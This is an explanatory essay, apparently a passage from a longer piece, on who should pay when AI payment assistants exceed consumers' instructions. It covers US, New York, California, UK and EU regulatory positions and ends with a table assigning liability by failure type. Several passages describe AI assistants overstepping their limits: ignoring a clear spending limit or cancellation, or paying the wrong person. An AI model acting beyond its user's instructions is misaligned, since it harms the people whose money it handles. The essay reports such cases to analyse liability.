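US federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general asked Congress to do the opposite (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). In June, New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said her department wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). By December, California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift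 losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney, speaking on a panel at The Clearing House's annual conference in November, said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney's view doesn't change who is liable today. The UK's FCA has so far asked firms to work out what liabilities they would take on, but hasn't assigned the losses itself. In the EU, the main development is the Payment Services Regulation, which is unfinished.

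### Who should bear the loss?

Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made the party that had not adopted them liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

Users are sometimes in the best position to prevent an unwanted payment, since only they know about a change of mind they haven't mentioned. If they could always pass the loss on, they would have less reason to read confirmations, and some would claim the assistant had made an error when they simply regretted a payment. But users are poorly placed to catch mistakes they can't see, and even when dangerous commands were visible, Anthropic's testers missed most of them.

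Banks can hold a payment, show their own confirmation and act on a cancellation. They can also absorb a £900 loss more easily than most tenants. But when an outside assistant sends the order, the bank may see only that the order is valid, not the conversation that led to it. Making banks pay for every mistake of this kind would give them another reason to keep outside assistants away from customers' accounts, as several large US banks already do.

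Merchants often already bear the loss on a credit card purchase. This seems fair if the merchant hid its terms or sent the wrong goods, but less so if it delivered what the assistant ordered. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the assistant's provider, while small ones usually can't. Too many disputes can lead a payment processor to penalise a merchant or drop it.

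The provider has a record of the conversation, decides when the assistant asks for confirmation, and can correct a fault for all its users. This makes the New York attorney's position convincing when an assistant ignores a clear instruction. The main objection is that providers would protect themselves by having their assistants ask about everything, and users would soon stop reading the questions. Many instructions are also unclear, and a provider can't reasonably guarantee that its assistant will always guess what the user meant.

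No single party is the best choice for every failure, so the rule should probably depend on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores a clear limit or cancellation | The provider |
| The assistant picks the wrong Sam and the screen doesn't distinguish them | Whoever designed the screen |
| The bank receives a valid cancellation in time and pays anyway | The bank |
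| The merchant charges more than the user approved | The merchant |
| The user approves a clear and correct screen, then changes their mind without telling anyone | The user |

The consumer could claim a refund from the bank, which could then recover the money from whoever was responsible. UK law already works this way for unauthorized payments made through a payment initiation service. The bank refunds the customer, and the service must compensate the bank immediately if it is liable. Extending this rule to obvious errors by AI assistants would spare users from working out which company's software had failed.

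For the rent, the bank and the provider are probably the same company, so the user has only one firm to complain to. That firm also holds most of the evidence, including the time of Wednesday's message. It should let the user download the conversation, because without proof of writing "make it next Monday", the user will find it much harder to show that the assistant missed the instruction.
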